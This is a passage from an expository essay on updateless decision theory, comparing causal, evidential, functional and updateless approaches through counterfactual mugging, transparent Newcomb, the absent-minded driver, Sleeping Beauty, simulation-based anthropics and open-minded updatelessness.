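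A comment under *Counterfactual Mugging* raises a different worry. Imagine a second being, No-mega, who pays $10,000 to agents that would have refused Omega. If there is a probability p of meeting No-mega and otherwise the agent meets Omega, paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and refusing is worth p × $10,000. Paying is the better policy only if p is below about 33%. This remains so after the agent has met Omega and can see that No-mega isn't there, assuming that No-mega's prediction concerns exactly this encounter. So even in a simple case, the updateless verdict depends on how likely the agent originally thought it was to meet beings that it now knows are absent. (Errors in the prior, including errors about mathematics, can therefore be costly.)

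### How an updateless agent still learns

An agent that never conditions its prior can still take evidence into account, as Wei Dai's second example shows. An urn contains five red and five white balls. Someone draws them out one at a time, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appears.

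The agent chooses a map from the colours drawn so far to its next forecast. The map's forecast after one red ball affects the score only when the first ball drawn is red. Four of the nine remaining balls are then red, so the best forecast is 4/9. After two red balls, it is 3/8. Ordinary conditioning gives the same forecasts, although the agent has only compared maps by its original prior.

In general, an updateless agent acts as if it had conditioned on an observation when its response to that observation affects neither the observation's probability nor what happens if it observes something else. The umbrella rule meets this condition, but counterfactual mugging does not, because the agent's response on tails affects what it receives on heads.

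Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the mugging in which the coin may be biased. The agent starts out thinking every degree of bias equally likely, and Omega lets it watch some trial tosses before the real one. Suppose Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those same trial tosses. With Nesov's payoffs, the agent should then pay if the chance of heads, given the trials, is above 1/101. After 100 tails in a row, that chance is 1/102, so the agent refuses.

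Suppose instead that Omega averages over all the trial tosses the agent might have seen, and pays out with a probability equal to the overall chance that the agent would hand over the money. Handing over the money after 100 tails now raises the expected reward in cases where the coin showed a different pattern, so the agent should pay whatever tosses it has seen, using them only to the extent that Omega does.

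### Two changes to the causal rule

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) separates two changes that turn an ordinary causal agent into one that does what it would have committed itself to doing. A causal graph represents each variable as a point and each direct influence as an arrow. A mechanised graph adds a second point for each variable, representing whatever determines how that variable responds to its causes. For a decision, this second point represents the agent's decision rule.

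In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, an arrow runs from the decision rule to the predictor's method of forecasting, because she bases her forecast on the rule. Another runs from her forecast to the act, because the agent sees the boxes before it chooses. Ordinary CDT intervenes on the act and conditions on what the agent has seen:

CDT: choose the act d with the highest E[U | do(act = d), observation]

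Suppose the agent sees that both boxes are full. It could choose a whole rule but still condition on the full boxes. It would then value a rule of leaving the $1,000 at $1,000,000 and a rule of taking both boxes at $1,001,000. It would take both, because conditioning on the contents leaves out of the calculation any effect the rule has on the money through the forecast.

The agent could instead stop conditioning on the contents but still intervene only on its act. It then reasons as it does when box B is opaque and again takes both boxes, because intervening on the act does not change the rule that the predictor examined.

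Only an agent that makes both changes leaves the money. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, and assuming that the agent takes the $1,000 whenever it finds box B empty, the two rules are worth:

Leave the $1,000 if box B is full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

Take both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

MacDermott and colleagues also use the graphs to avoid a puzzle about such cases. If an agent's rule is to take one box only when box B is empty, no forecast of its act can be right. The puzzle disappears if the predictor forecasts one part of the rule, namely what the agent would do on seeing a full box.

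### Where functional decision theory fits

Under functional decision theory (FDT), Yudkowsky and Soares's rival to CDT and EDT, an agent should choose the output that it wants every instance of its decision procedure to give. MacDermott and colleagues describe FDT as CDT with the two changes above and a different notion of causation. FDT's formula is E[U | do(rule = r)], where the intervention changes an abstract computation and therefore everything that runs it.

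When an agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself, its choice depends on which notion of causation it uses. Neither player observes anything about the other's choice, so it makes no difference whether the agent conditions on its observations. The agent defects if intervening on its rule means changing the program in its own machine, because the copy's program stays the same. It cooperates if intervening means changing what their shared source code computes, because both programs then change together.

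Combining the updateless and ordinary ("updateful") ways of choosing with three ways of calculating expected utility gives six theories:

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
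| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

This simplifies FDT slightly. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the agent chooses only what its procedure returns for the present observation, as in UDT 1.0, so it could presumably get stuck on the red button. MacDermott and colleagues treat FDT as choosing the whole rule. They would also group UDT with FDT, although Wei Dai intended UDT to be closer to EDT, and neither UDT nor FDT has a complete formal definition.

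FDT has a practical difficulty that the other updateless theories avoid. An experimenter could in principle estimate a rule's ordinary causal effects by randomly assigning rules to similar agents and recording how they do. But nobody can run the trial FDT would need, in which a given program computes something different everywhere it exists. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that FDT agents cannot yet learn what they need to know, even in principle, and suggest updateless EDT as an adequate substitute. It needs only observed correlations and seems to disagree with FDT only in cases that some philosophers consider badly defined.

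### Why such an agent has no reason to replace itself

A causal agent rewrites itself because its later selves will judge acts by a standard it does not share. An updateless agent's later selves use the same prior, utilities and list of maps as it does, so they select the same map. This suggests that the agent has nothing to gain from a rewrite, though the full argument takes a few steps.

- Rewriting itself is one of the acts available to the agent, so some of the maps it compares include a rewrite.
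- Each of those maps produces a certain pattern of outward behaviour. Another map produces the same pattern without any rewrite, because the agent simply does at each point what the rewritten program would have done.
- If payoffs depend only on outward behaviour, the two maps are worth the same.
- The agent already chooses the best of all the maps, including the one without the rewrite. No rewrite can improve on that.

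Demski and colleagues turn this into a theorem about UDT 1.1. They say that a property "tiles" if an agent that has it has no motive to change it, by analogy with a tile that repeats across a floor. Earlier research on tiling studied agents that had to prove that their successors' actions were good. Löb's theorem was an obstacle for these agents. It implies that a consistent formal system can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The agents therefore could not give blanket approval to successors that used the same proof methods as they did. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that agents that reason with probabilities do not face this obstacle.

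The theorem needs a fairness assumption, which is the third step of the argument. Without one, the environment could punish agents for staying as they are. Demski and colleagues also assume that edits always work as intended.

They find this first theorem unsatisfying because UDT 1.1 settles every act in one enormous calculation. The earlier self has already made every choice, so it never needs to trust the later self to choose well. No real agent could plan for every possible observation in this way. They return to UDT 1.0 to look for a result in which the agent trusts its later self without knowing exactly what that self will do.

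An agent that follows UDT 1.0 can have a reason to edit itself, as the button game suggests. If it expects to press red on its second turn, it would gain by forcing that turn to green and pressing green now. Demski and colleagues' second theorem excludes such cases by assuming that whenever some map is at least as good as the agent's actual one, each act in that map also looks at least as good as the agent's actual act. Under this assumption, the agent never strictly prefers to edit itself. They call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable", since it amounts to the agent believing that its own decisions are good.

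Their third theorem gives the agent grounds for that belief. It considers only edits that fix the agent's response to one other observation and do not trigger further edits. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Editing a later choice is worth exactly as much as pretending to make the edit while already being an agent that would choose that way. This is a more detailed fairness assumption.
2. That is worth no more than the best available combination of a present act without an edit and a later choice.
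3. The agent knows that its later self will follow UDT 1.0, and it expects this rule to find the later half of the best combination.
4. So the best act without an edit is worth at least as much as the edit.

The proof depends mostly on its third step, which assumes that the agent's separate choices will not clash the way they can in the button game. This step also assumes that the agent values its later choice as highly as if it knew what the choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. The proof also requires the agent to calculate expectations about its own expectations, which raises self-reference problems that they leave open.

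They present these results as mathematical sketches. In all three theorems the agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself, so it could still be indifferent and make a pointless edit. Still, the first theorem describes a real advantage over ordinary CDT and EDT, which would both fail the same test in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes.

### Paying when the loss is certain

In a 2019 critique of FDT, the philosopher William MacAskill objects that stability does little for an agent that is about to lose money for nothing. He defends a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that knows for certain what each available act will bring should choose the act that brings the most. The hitchhiker who pays in the city violates this principle, as do the agent that hands Omega $100 and the one that leaves $1,000 in a transparent box. *On Functional Decision Theory* likewise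 counts taking both transparent boxes as rational because it is guaranteed to pay $1,000 more.

MacAskill's Bomb case is a vivid example of this loss. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs $100. Left is free but visibly contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there if and only if she predicted that the agent would take Right, and she left a note saying that she had predicted Right. Her predictions fail once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent is alone in the universe, so its choice has no further consequences.

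Under FDT, the agent should take Left. From the earlier standpoint, an agent that would take Right on seeing a bomb will almost certainly find one and pay $100. If it would take Left instead, it will almost certainly find the box empty and pay nothing. It burns only if the predictor has erred, which happens once in a trillion trillion predictions, so Left is the better policy for any agent that values its life at less than about $10²⁶. People accept much larger risks to save much less money when they cross a road to reach a cheaper shop.

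MacAskill answers that the agent can see the bomb, so the risk it faces is not tiny. Most people share this reaction, perhaps partly because the story is hard to believe. Anyone who really saw a bomb and such a note should suspect that the predictor was less reliable than advertised. With ordinary error rates, the two sides agree. An agent that values its life at $10 million takes Left only if the predictor errs less than about once in 100,000 cases, and otherwise it pays the $100. But the case stipulates that the agent believes the figures, so doubt about the predictor explains some of the reaction without settling the question of principle.

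A defender has to accept the conclusion, but can try to make it less strange by pointing out that an agent that would take Left hardly ever sees a bomb. This reply doesn't work for counterfactual mugging, where an agent that would pay loses $100 half the time, so the defender has to appeal to the size of the gain in the other half.

Guaranteed Payoffs also has an awkward result. In the symmetrical mugging, an agent that follows it keeps its $100 however the coin lands and misses a guaranteed gain of $9,900. The principle restates the argument from control for cases of full information, so it gives no independent reason to stop to someone who already judges agents by their policies. MacAskill's case still shows that such a person must accept choices made from the earlier standpoint even when the agent can see that the one outcome treated as negligible from that standpoint has happened.

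### Does one choice have to maximise expected utility?

Another objection concerns updateless agents' use of expected utility to rank their maps. People often defend expected utility with money pumps, which exploit an agent whose choices conflict. But an updateless agent makes only one choice, of a whole map, and then carries it out, so it has no second choice that could conflict with the first. Its separate acts may still look incoherent, as when an agent that wants money gives Omega $100 for nothing.

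Suppose then that an agent ranks maps by their worst outcome. In counterfactual mugging it refuses to pay, because the worst outcome of refusing is losing nothing and the worst outcome of paying is losing $100. No one can exploit this agent by offering it a series of deals, because its map already accounts for every deal it might meet. The usual argument that an agent could be led into a sure loss therefore gives it no reason to prefer the map on which it pays, which has an expected value of $4,950.

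A defender of expected utility can answer that some arguments for it do not rely on a series of choices. The axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, for example, concern how an agent ranks gambles at a single time. But someone who ranks policies by their worst outcome rejects one of those axioms, and the defender can no longer point to a loss that this would cause.

Dominance justifies part of the formula. Even an agent with one choice should avoid a map if another does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some. If the agent can randomise, any map that passes this test maximises some weighted sum of its utilities in the different states, for the same reason that a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of two parties' utilities. This sum has the form of expected utility, but the argument doesn't require the weights to be the agent's probabilities. In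 counterfactual mugging, neither policy dominates the other, and refusing is best for any agent that gives heads a weight below 1/101. To show that the agent should pay, a defender of updateless choice needs a further reason why an agent that has already seen a fair coin land tails should still give each side a weight of one half.

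## Can causal reasoning arrive at the best plan by itself?

An updateless agent finds the best plan by ranking its options without regard to what it has seen. A causal agent could try to get the same result by choosing a whole policy instead of a single act. Everitt and colleagues extended causal decision theory (CDT) to sequences of choices and proved that choosing a whole policy makes no difference.

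In their model, the agent knows its history h, which is everything it has done and seen so far. It does not know the hidden state s, which may include what a predictor has written down. Let a be the policy's next act and o the next observation. Then:

P(o | h, do(policy)) = Σ P(s | h) × P(o | s, h, a) = P(o | h, do(a))

The policy's later acts drop out of the sum because they come too late to affect o and, since the agent sets them by intervention, they provide no evidence about s.

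Evidential agents do have a choice between conditioning on their whole policy and conditioning only on their next act. Suppose the agent who may have the cat parasite can first pay a doctor to test for it and remove it. An agent that conditions on its whole policy notices that it would not pet a kitten, takes this as a sign of health and skips the doctor, while one that conditions only on its next act goes to the doctor.

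A causal agent that chooses a policy therefore still differs from an updateless one in two ways. Its weights P(s | h) depend on what it has seen, and its policy cannot alter s. In Newcomb's problem, once the prediction has been made, s includes the contents of box B, so the agent takes both boxes.

But the formula assumes the agent knows which step of its history it has reached. If it doesn't, s may depend on the act the agent is about to perform.

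### The absent-minded driver

The standard example of such an agent involves no predictor. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar who is planning his drive home. The second highway exit leads home, which is worth 4 to him. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same, and at either one he will not remember whether he has already passed the other.

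He therefore cannot plan to leave only at the second exit. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He can do better by leaving it to chance. If he continues with probability p at each junction, his plan is worth:

V(p) = p² × 1 + p × (1 − p) × 4 = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it is worth 4/3.

When he reaches a junction, he has to consider which one it might be. A driver with this plan always reaches the first junction and reaches the second two times in three, so three-fifths of his visits to junctions are to the first. Suppose he gives a credence of 3/5 to being at the first junction and reconsiders his whole strategy. Continuing with probability p is worth 4p − 3p² at the first junction and 4 − 3p at the second. The weighted average is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 for his original plan. He seems to have reason to change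 his plan, although he wants the same things as before and knew in the bar that he would reach a junction.

This calculation assumes that he can decide now what he will do at both junctions. A causal agent treats only its present act as under its control, and expects to follow the plan at the other junction:

| | At the first junction (3/5) | At the second junction (2/5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
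| Continue now | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Exit now | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |

The 2 is his expected payoff at the second junction, where he will get 1 with probability 2/3 and 4 with probability 1/3. Both acts are worth 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, likewise conclude that planning and acting involve different considerations but are not inconsistent.

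The result depends on his credence c that he is at the first junction. Continuing is worth 1 + c and exiting is worth 4 × (1 − c), so the two are equal only when c is 3/5. If c is 1/2, exiting is worth more, so he would exit.

We can see why 3/5 works by letting the driver expect to continue with any probability p. His credence in the first junction is then 1/(1 + p), and the value of continuing minus the value of exiting is:

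(4 − 6p) / (1 + p)

The numerator is the slope of V(p), or how fast the value of the whole plan rises with p. At the best plan the slope is zero, so neither act looks better than the other. Comparing acts this way only works for small changes in p. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) points out that the causal value of an act is a first-order approximation and can be unreliable far from the agent's current policy. For example, a driver who tosses a coin at each junction expects a payoff of 1.25. Continuing looks better to him than exiting, and he would gain by continuing slightly more often, but always continuing would get him only 1.

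### Objections to this solution

Piccione and Rubinstein, in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), reply that the driver need not treat his choice at the other junction as fixed. Whatever he decides now, he will face an identical situation if he reaches another junction, and they ask what "mysterious psychic process" would convince him that a change now is no evidence about what he will do then. If he assumes that he will follow any new strategy at later junctions too, the only plan he would not revise on reaching a junction is to exit with probability 5/9, which is worth about 1.19 when judged from the bar. A causal agent can accept that its act is evidence about what happens at the other junction but deny that it causes what happens there.

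They also think the puzzle is sharpest if the driver cannot randomise. If he expects always to continue, he is equally likely to be at either junction, so exiting is worth 2 and continuing is worth 1. If he expects always to exit, he must be at the first junction, so continuing is worth 4 because he will exit at the next one. So neither plan is ratifiable.

Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern also noticed that the driver values his trip at 4/3 in the bar but at 1.6 when he reaches a junction. Suppose that at every junction he can stop for a guaranteed payoff of 1.5. The best plan is now to stop at the first opportunity. But a driver who expects to turn down the offer and follow his old plan will turn it down, because 1.6 is more than 1.5, and he will average only 4/3. Accepting the offer is also ratifiable, so causal reasoning permits the best plan but doesn't require it.

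### Beliefs about where one is

Beliefs about which person, copy or moment one is are called self-locating beliefs. Piccione and Rubinstein require the driver's credence in a junction to match the long-run proportion of his visits that are to that junction. Later work calls this rule generalised thirding:

Credence in being at point s = expected number of times at s / expected number of times at any point the agent cannot tell apart from s

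The name comes from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they wake her twice and make her forget the first awakening. Thirders hold that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/3, because only a third of the expected awakenings follow heads. Halfers say 1/2, since she knew all along that she would wake. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) compares general versions of both rules.

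Suppose that at every awakening Beauty may bet on heads, winning $3 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong. If she always bets, she loses $0.50 on average, because she loses twice after tails. A causal thirder values each bet at 1/3 × $3 − 2/3 × $2, or about −$0.33, and declines. A causal halfer values it at $0.50 and accepts. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) proves that a causal thirder chooses the best policy in every such game where the total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from each awakening, and that a causal halfer may not.

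This supports thirding only for someone who already accepts CDT. An evidential halfer would also decline the bet, because she would take betting now as evidence that she bets at both awakenings after tails.

### An agent that may be a simulation

The driver's uncertainty comes from a poor memory. A predictor can create the same kind of uncertainty in an agent whose memory is perfect, if she makes her forecast by simulating the agent. Scott Aaronson, Radford Neal and others have used this idea to argue that a causal agent should take one box in Newcomb's problem. If the simulation has the same experiences as the real agent, the agent cannot tell which of the two it is. In the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in box B. In reality, taking one box loses $1,000. If each is equally likely, one-boxing is better by:

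0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

One-boxing remains better as long as the agent's credence that it is the simulation is above 1 in 1,001.

This works only if the simulated copy cares about the money the real agent will receive. If it cares only about what happens to itself, it gains nothing from filling the box, so taking both boxes seems at least as good whether the agent is real or simulated. An agent whose goal is to fund a hospital easily meets this condition, because the hospital benefits whichever copy caused the payment. A person who wants the money for their own enjoyment meets it only if they regard the real version's enjoyment as their own.

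The predictor need not be perfect. Suppose she is right 75% of the time because she tosses a coin, fills box B at random on heads, and runs a simulation of the agent on tails. The agent's credence that it is the simulation is then 1/3 by thirding and 1/4 by halfing, and with $1,000,000 at stake it takes one box under either rule. If the prize in box B is only $2,500, the two rules lead to different choices. One-boxing is then worth $1,875 ex ante and two-boxing $1,625. A causal thirder takes one box (1/3 × $2,500 is more than 2/3 × $1,000), but a causal halfer takes both (1/4 × $2,500 is less than 3/4 × $1,000).

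The argument also applies to predictions made before an agent rewrites itself. In the example with two predictors, the early predictor may have forecast which program the agent would choose by running her scan of the agent as a simulation. If so, the agent choosing a program at 7 may be that simulation. It then has a causal reason to install a program that takes one box in her game too, instead of Son-of-CDT.

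### Predictors that do not simulate

Most predictors, such as employers judging a candidate, do not run a copy of the person. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer ask whether a causal agent can reason as though they did. Their model includes "dependants", parts of the world whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy in a specified way. An exact copy is a dependant that always has the same policy as the agent. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor who is right 75% of the time is a dependant that fills the box with probability 0.25 + 0.5p, where p is the agent's probability of taking one box. The model assigns utility only to the final outcome, so it assumes that every copy cares about the real payoff. The ex ante value of a policy is the expected utility given that the agent has that policy and the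 dependants respond to it.

Some dependants behave exactly as if they ran a fixed number of simulations and applied a rule to the results. Cooper and colleagues show that this is possible if and only if the dependence is a polynomial with no negative coefficients. In these cases the agent can apply thirding to the imagined simulations, and every policy that is best ex ante is ratifiable. Adding simulations can approximate any continuous dependence arbitrarily closely.

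They also propose a rule that needs no simulations, which they call generalised generalised thirding. Suppose the agent's policy shifts slightly towards act a. The dependant's policy will then shift towards some response, at ρ times the rate of the agent's own shift. The agent's credence that it is choosing in the dependant's place at point s is proportional to:

ρ × expected number of times the dependant acts at s

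If the agent is in the dependant's place, choosing *a* produces that response. For the 75% predictor, we can set ρ to 1. The agent then has credence 1/2 that it is in the predictor's place, where taking one box fills box B with probability 0.75 and taking both fills it with probability 0.25. In expectation, one-boxing is better by 0.5 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $249,500.

The main theorem applies whenever the dependence is differentiable, meaning it has a well-defined slope everywhere. In that case, a policy is ratifiable for a causal agent with these beliefs if and only if no small shift towards any act would raise the policy's ex ante value. Every best policy meets this condition, for the same reason the driver's plan did.

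### Where the method falls short

Other policies, including very bad ones, can also pass the test. In an example from the same paper, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with her twin Theodora. Theodora must choose twice, without remembering her first choice, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Each time, she behaves as if she ran three simulations of Dorothea, then copied the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. Dorothea therefore has a credence of 6/7 that she is one of the six simulations. Three policies are ratifiable: never cooperating, which is worth about 2.08; cooperating with a probability of about 36%, which is worth about 1.68 and is the worst policy available; and cooperating with a probability of about 88%, which is worth about 2.19 and is the best.

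The same thing happens in MacAskill's Bomb case if the predictor simulated the agent seeing a bomb in the left-hand box. An agent that expects to pay $100 for the right-hand box knows that its real self will face a bomb, so it thinks it is as likely to be real as simulated. It won't risk its life at those odds to save $100, so it pays. An agent that expects to take the left-hand box will meet a real bomb only if the predictor has made an error, so it concludes that it is almost certainly the simulation and takes that box. In both cases the agent does what it expected to do, so causal reasoning does not single out the updateless choice.

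The method can also fail completely when a dependence jumps suddenly, as it could if a predictor treated an agent that is certain to take one box differently from one that is 99.99% likely to. Cooper and colleagues prove that no theory of self-locating belief that meets two modest conditions can make the best policy ratifiable in every such case. The first condition is that the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy of itself that may exist, and treats its choice as affecting what that copy does. The second is that the agent gives no credence to being in a situation that cannot arise.

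Causal reasoning also fails for agents that cannot randomise independently of their simulations. Suppose the seller who offers two boxes for $1 each simulates the buyer once. She puts $3 in the box that the simulation doesn't buy, or in either box at random if it buys neither. If the buyer and the simulation can randomise independently, the best policy is to pick a box at random, which gains $0.50 on average. If they always choose alike, any box the buyer picks is empty, so the best policy is to buy nothing. But a causal buyer that expects to buy nothing calculates that buying would gain $0.50 on average if it is real, and that its choice makes no difference if it is simulated. It therefore buys a box if it gives any credence to being real. A deterministic program is in this position when a predictor runs its source code, so causal reasoning fails for one of the kinds of agent that accurate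 predictors are most likely to meet.

### How natural are the modified beliefs?

If a predictor runs a detailed simulation, the agent can reasonably wonder whether it is in one. Without simulations, it is harder to defend an agent's uncertainty about who it is. Suppose twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma wear shoes of different colours, so each can look down and see which one she is. On an ordinary view of evidence, she should then give no credence to being the other twin, and a causal agent will defect. To get the best policy, Cooper and colleagues have to let her give some credence to being someone whose observations differ from her own.

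They suggest that an agent should identify with anything that behaves exactly as it does, even if the two differ in other ways. This is close to logical decision theory, but a logical decision theorist sees both the real act and the prediction as results of one choice, while the causal agent thinks it is determining only one of them and doesn't know which.

The credences are also not unique. With the 75% predictor, the agent's credence in being simulated was 1/3 on the coin-toss model, while its credence in being in the predictor's place was 1/2 when ρ was 1. Both lead to one-boxing, and the theorem ensures that the same policies are ratifiable for every permitted value of ρ. But if several different credences work equally well, it is hard to see any of them as an estimate of where the agent is. In the method's favour, the rule is not allowed to depend on the agent's utilities, so the agent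 is not just believing whatever would get it the best outcome. Even so, outside cases of real simulation, the rule looks more like a way to restate policy choice in causal language than an independent reason to choose the best policy.

### What each side has to concede

Critics of CDT have to accept that causal reasoning alone does not lead to two-boxing. The causal agent takes both boxes because it is also sure that it is the real agent, choosing after the prediction. Without that certainty, an agent can keep updating and consider only the effects of its present act, and still have no reason to deviate from the best plan.

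Defenders of CDT have to give up more, because the method supports the plan with the highest expected utility conditional on the agent's having it, which is an evidential standard. A causalist who thinks two-boxing is rational has no reason to want beliefs that lead to one-boxing, and should see the simulation argument as a special case in which the agent may really affect the prediction. The method also doesn't help an agent that knows where it is. In counterfactual mugging, Omega never lies, so if it tells an agent that the coin landed tails, the agent cannot be in a simulation that Omega runs after heads. A causal agent therefore still refuses to pay.

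## Which earlier standpoint should bind the agent?

An updateless agent pays Omega because it judges its policy from an earlier standpoint, at which the coin could still land heads. But every agent has many earlier standpoints, some of them badly informed. If one of them is to bind the agent, the agent has to know which one and what prior to use.

An updateless agent does respond to evidence, as its forecasts for the urn showed, though a common objection is that it refuses to learn. Only the prior it uses to rank its policies stays fixed. That prior can still do harm, because it may give weight to the wrong possibilities or omit others. It may also date from before the agent worked out some important piece of mathematics.

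### Worlds the agent can see it is not in

An ordinary Bayesian agent can safely start with a very broad prior, since evidence gradually removes the false hypotheses. A broad prior can be dangerous for an updateless agent, because it keeps those hypotheses in the calculation that ranks its policies. *In defense of open minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) illustrates the danger with Lizard World, a world where the agent might have found itself instead of Earth. The lizards admire agents that act on their updated beliefs, and they reward any agent whose policy is to refuse Omega on Earth.

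Suppose the prior gives Lizard World a probability of 1% and the reward there is $1,000,000. With Nesov's payoffs, a policy of paying Omega is worth 0.99 × $4,950, or about $4,900, and a policy of refusing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,000. The agent therefore refuses Omega on Earth, although it can see that there are no lizards. No-mega, who rewards agents that would refuse Omega, had the same effect, and a broad prior contains countless hypotheses of this kind.

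One reader objected that worlds rewarding refusal should be balanced by worlds punishing it. Demski agreed that he had overstated the problem but doubted that everything would cancel out. Another reader pointed out that ordinary Bayesians face a similar problem, since they might give up apples for life in case a god rewards this after death. The problem does seem worse for updateless agents, because they have to consider everything they once thought possible, not just the hypotheses that fit what they have seen.

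A fixed prior can also stop an agent from learning what it ought to value. In an example from the same discussion, a program doesn't yet know whether rainbows or puppies are worth making. It gives each a probability of one half, and will find out before it acts. Making rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are valuable, while making puppies is worth only 90 if puppies are valuable, because they are harder to produce. Finding out and acting accordingly seems best, unless the values are "nosy", meaning that they also cover what the program would have made in the other case.

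| Policy | Expected value, ordinary values | Expected value, nosy values |
|---|---|---|
| Make whatever proves valuable | 95 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |

If the program has nosy values, it makes rainbows even after learning that only puppies matter. It isn't obvious that anyone has such values, but a broad prior over possible values would probably include some.

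### The same coin every week

In another of Demski's examples, Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given $10,000 every week to an agent that would have paid each time. Under the prior, heads still has a probability of one half, so if it was right to pay once, it is right to keep paying forever. Demski expects many people who would pay at first to feel foolish by the hundredth week.

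Demski considers a requirement he calls Eventual Learning, under which the agent still chooses policies by a prior, but the prior slowly takes in more of the agent's evidence. Such an agent may pay Omega for years, but it will eventually take the toss into account and stop. This brings back the conflict between selves. Each further week of payment is worth $4,950 when judged from before the toss, so the earlier self would want to bind the later one to keep paying. Demski does not insist on the requirement, and uses it mainly to show how far an updateless agent can be from learning.

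He also sketches a bargain between the self that sees heads and the self that sees tails. Suppose Omega will come five times and the agent has $500. Expected value favours paying every time. A standard bargaining rule, due to John Nash, instead maximises the product of what the two selves end up with:

| Number of payments | After tails | After heads | Product (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 0.25 |
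| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4.20 |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6.15 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6.10 |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | 4.05 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then stops. In Critch's theorem the parties' weights shift with their predictions, but here the weights depend on how much each party stands to lose. The proposal is weak because the self that sees tails gains nothing from the deal and so has no motive to make it. To supply a motive, Demski has to imagine the deal as part of a larger one.

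In the comments on Demski's essay, Martín Soto replied that such compromises still leave the agent with the same choice. An agent can use its new knowledge on some of Omega's visits and ignore it on others, but on each visit it must do one or the other. If it updates, someone may exploit what it has learned, and if it never updates, it is stuck with its first prior forever. He thinks there is no general way to tell in advance which facts are safe to act on, so he recommends studying the situations that agents are likely to meet.

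Only the extreme option avoids conflict in every situation. If an agent updates on only some facts, then for each of those facts it has an earlier self that might prefer to prevent the update. Demski thinks this compromise is better than having the agent obey imaginary lizards, though he accepts that it is not perfectly stable.

### Possibilities the earlier self never thought of

So far, the agent's prior has at least included the possibilities that turned out to be true. In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask what an updateless agent should do when it discovers a possibility it had never conceived of.

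Their example is a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. Alice gets 0 if she keeps going and the other driver swerves, −1 if she swerves and the other keeps going, and −10 if they crash. The other driver moves first but can predict Alice's policy perfectly. If her policy is to keep going whatever he does, he will swerve, but if she would swerve on seeing him keep going, he will keep going. She therefore adopts the first policy and expects to get 0.

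To her surprise, he keeps going. It now occurs to Alice that he may be a "crazy" driver, one who never swerves whatever he predicts. A closed-minded agent follows its original plan and crashes. An open-minded agent asks what probability c it should have given to crazy drivers at the start, if it had thought of them, and then follows the policy that was best by that revised prior:

Always keep going: −10 × c

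Swerve if he keeps going: −1

Alice should swerve if c is above 10%. She is still updateless, because she does not condition on having seen the other driver keep going. If c is 5%, she keeps going and crashes, even though she now knows the other driver is crazy, since a normal one would have foreseen her policy and swerved.

Choosing c is difficult. Treating the two kinds of driver as equally likely gives one half, but that is arbitrary. Reverse Bayesianism, a popular proposal, preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the old hypotheses but does not determine how much probability the new one should get. Critics also object that discovering a new possibility can be evidence about the old hypotheses. Alice could have kept some probability in reserve for "something I haven't thought of". In the discussion of *Open minded updatelessness*, its three authors agreed that this would make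 her more cautious, but she would still have to decide what to do once she had a specific new hypothesis.

Open-mindedness also lets normal drivers exploit Alice. A normal driver who knows that she would revise her prior can keep going so that she thinks of crazy drivers and swerves. She then gets −1 instead of the 0 she would have got by staying closed-minded. Macé and colleagues prove that no version of updatelessness can both be optimal by the revised prior and avoid this kind of exploitation in every case. They prefer optimality. An agent that closes its mind whenever someone could exploit it would expect to get −10 × c, which is worse than −1 by its own revised prior.

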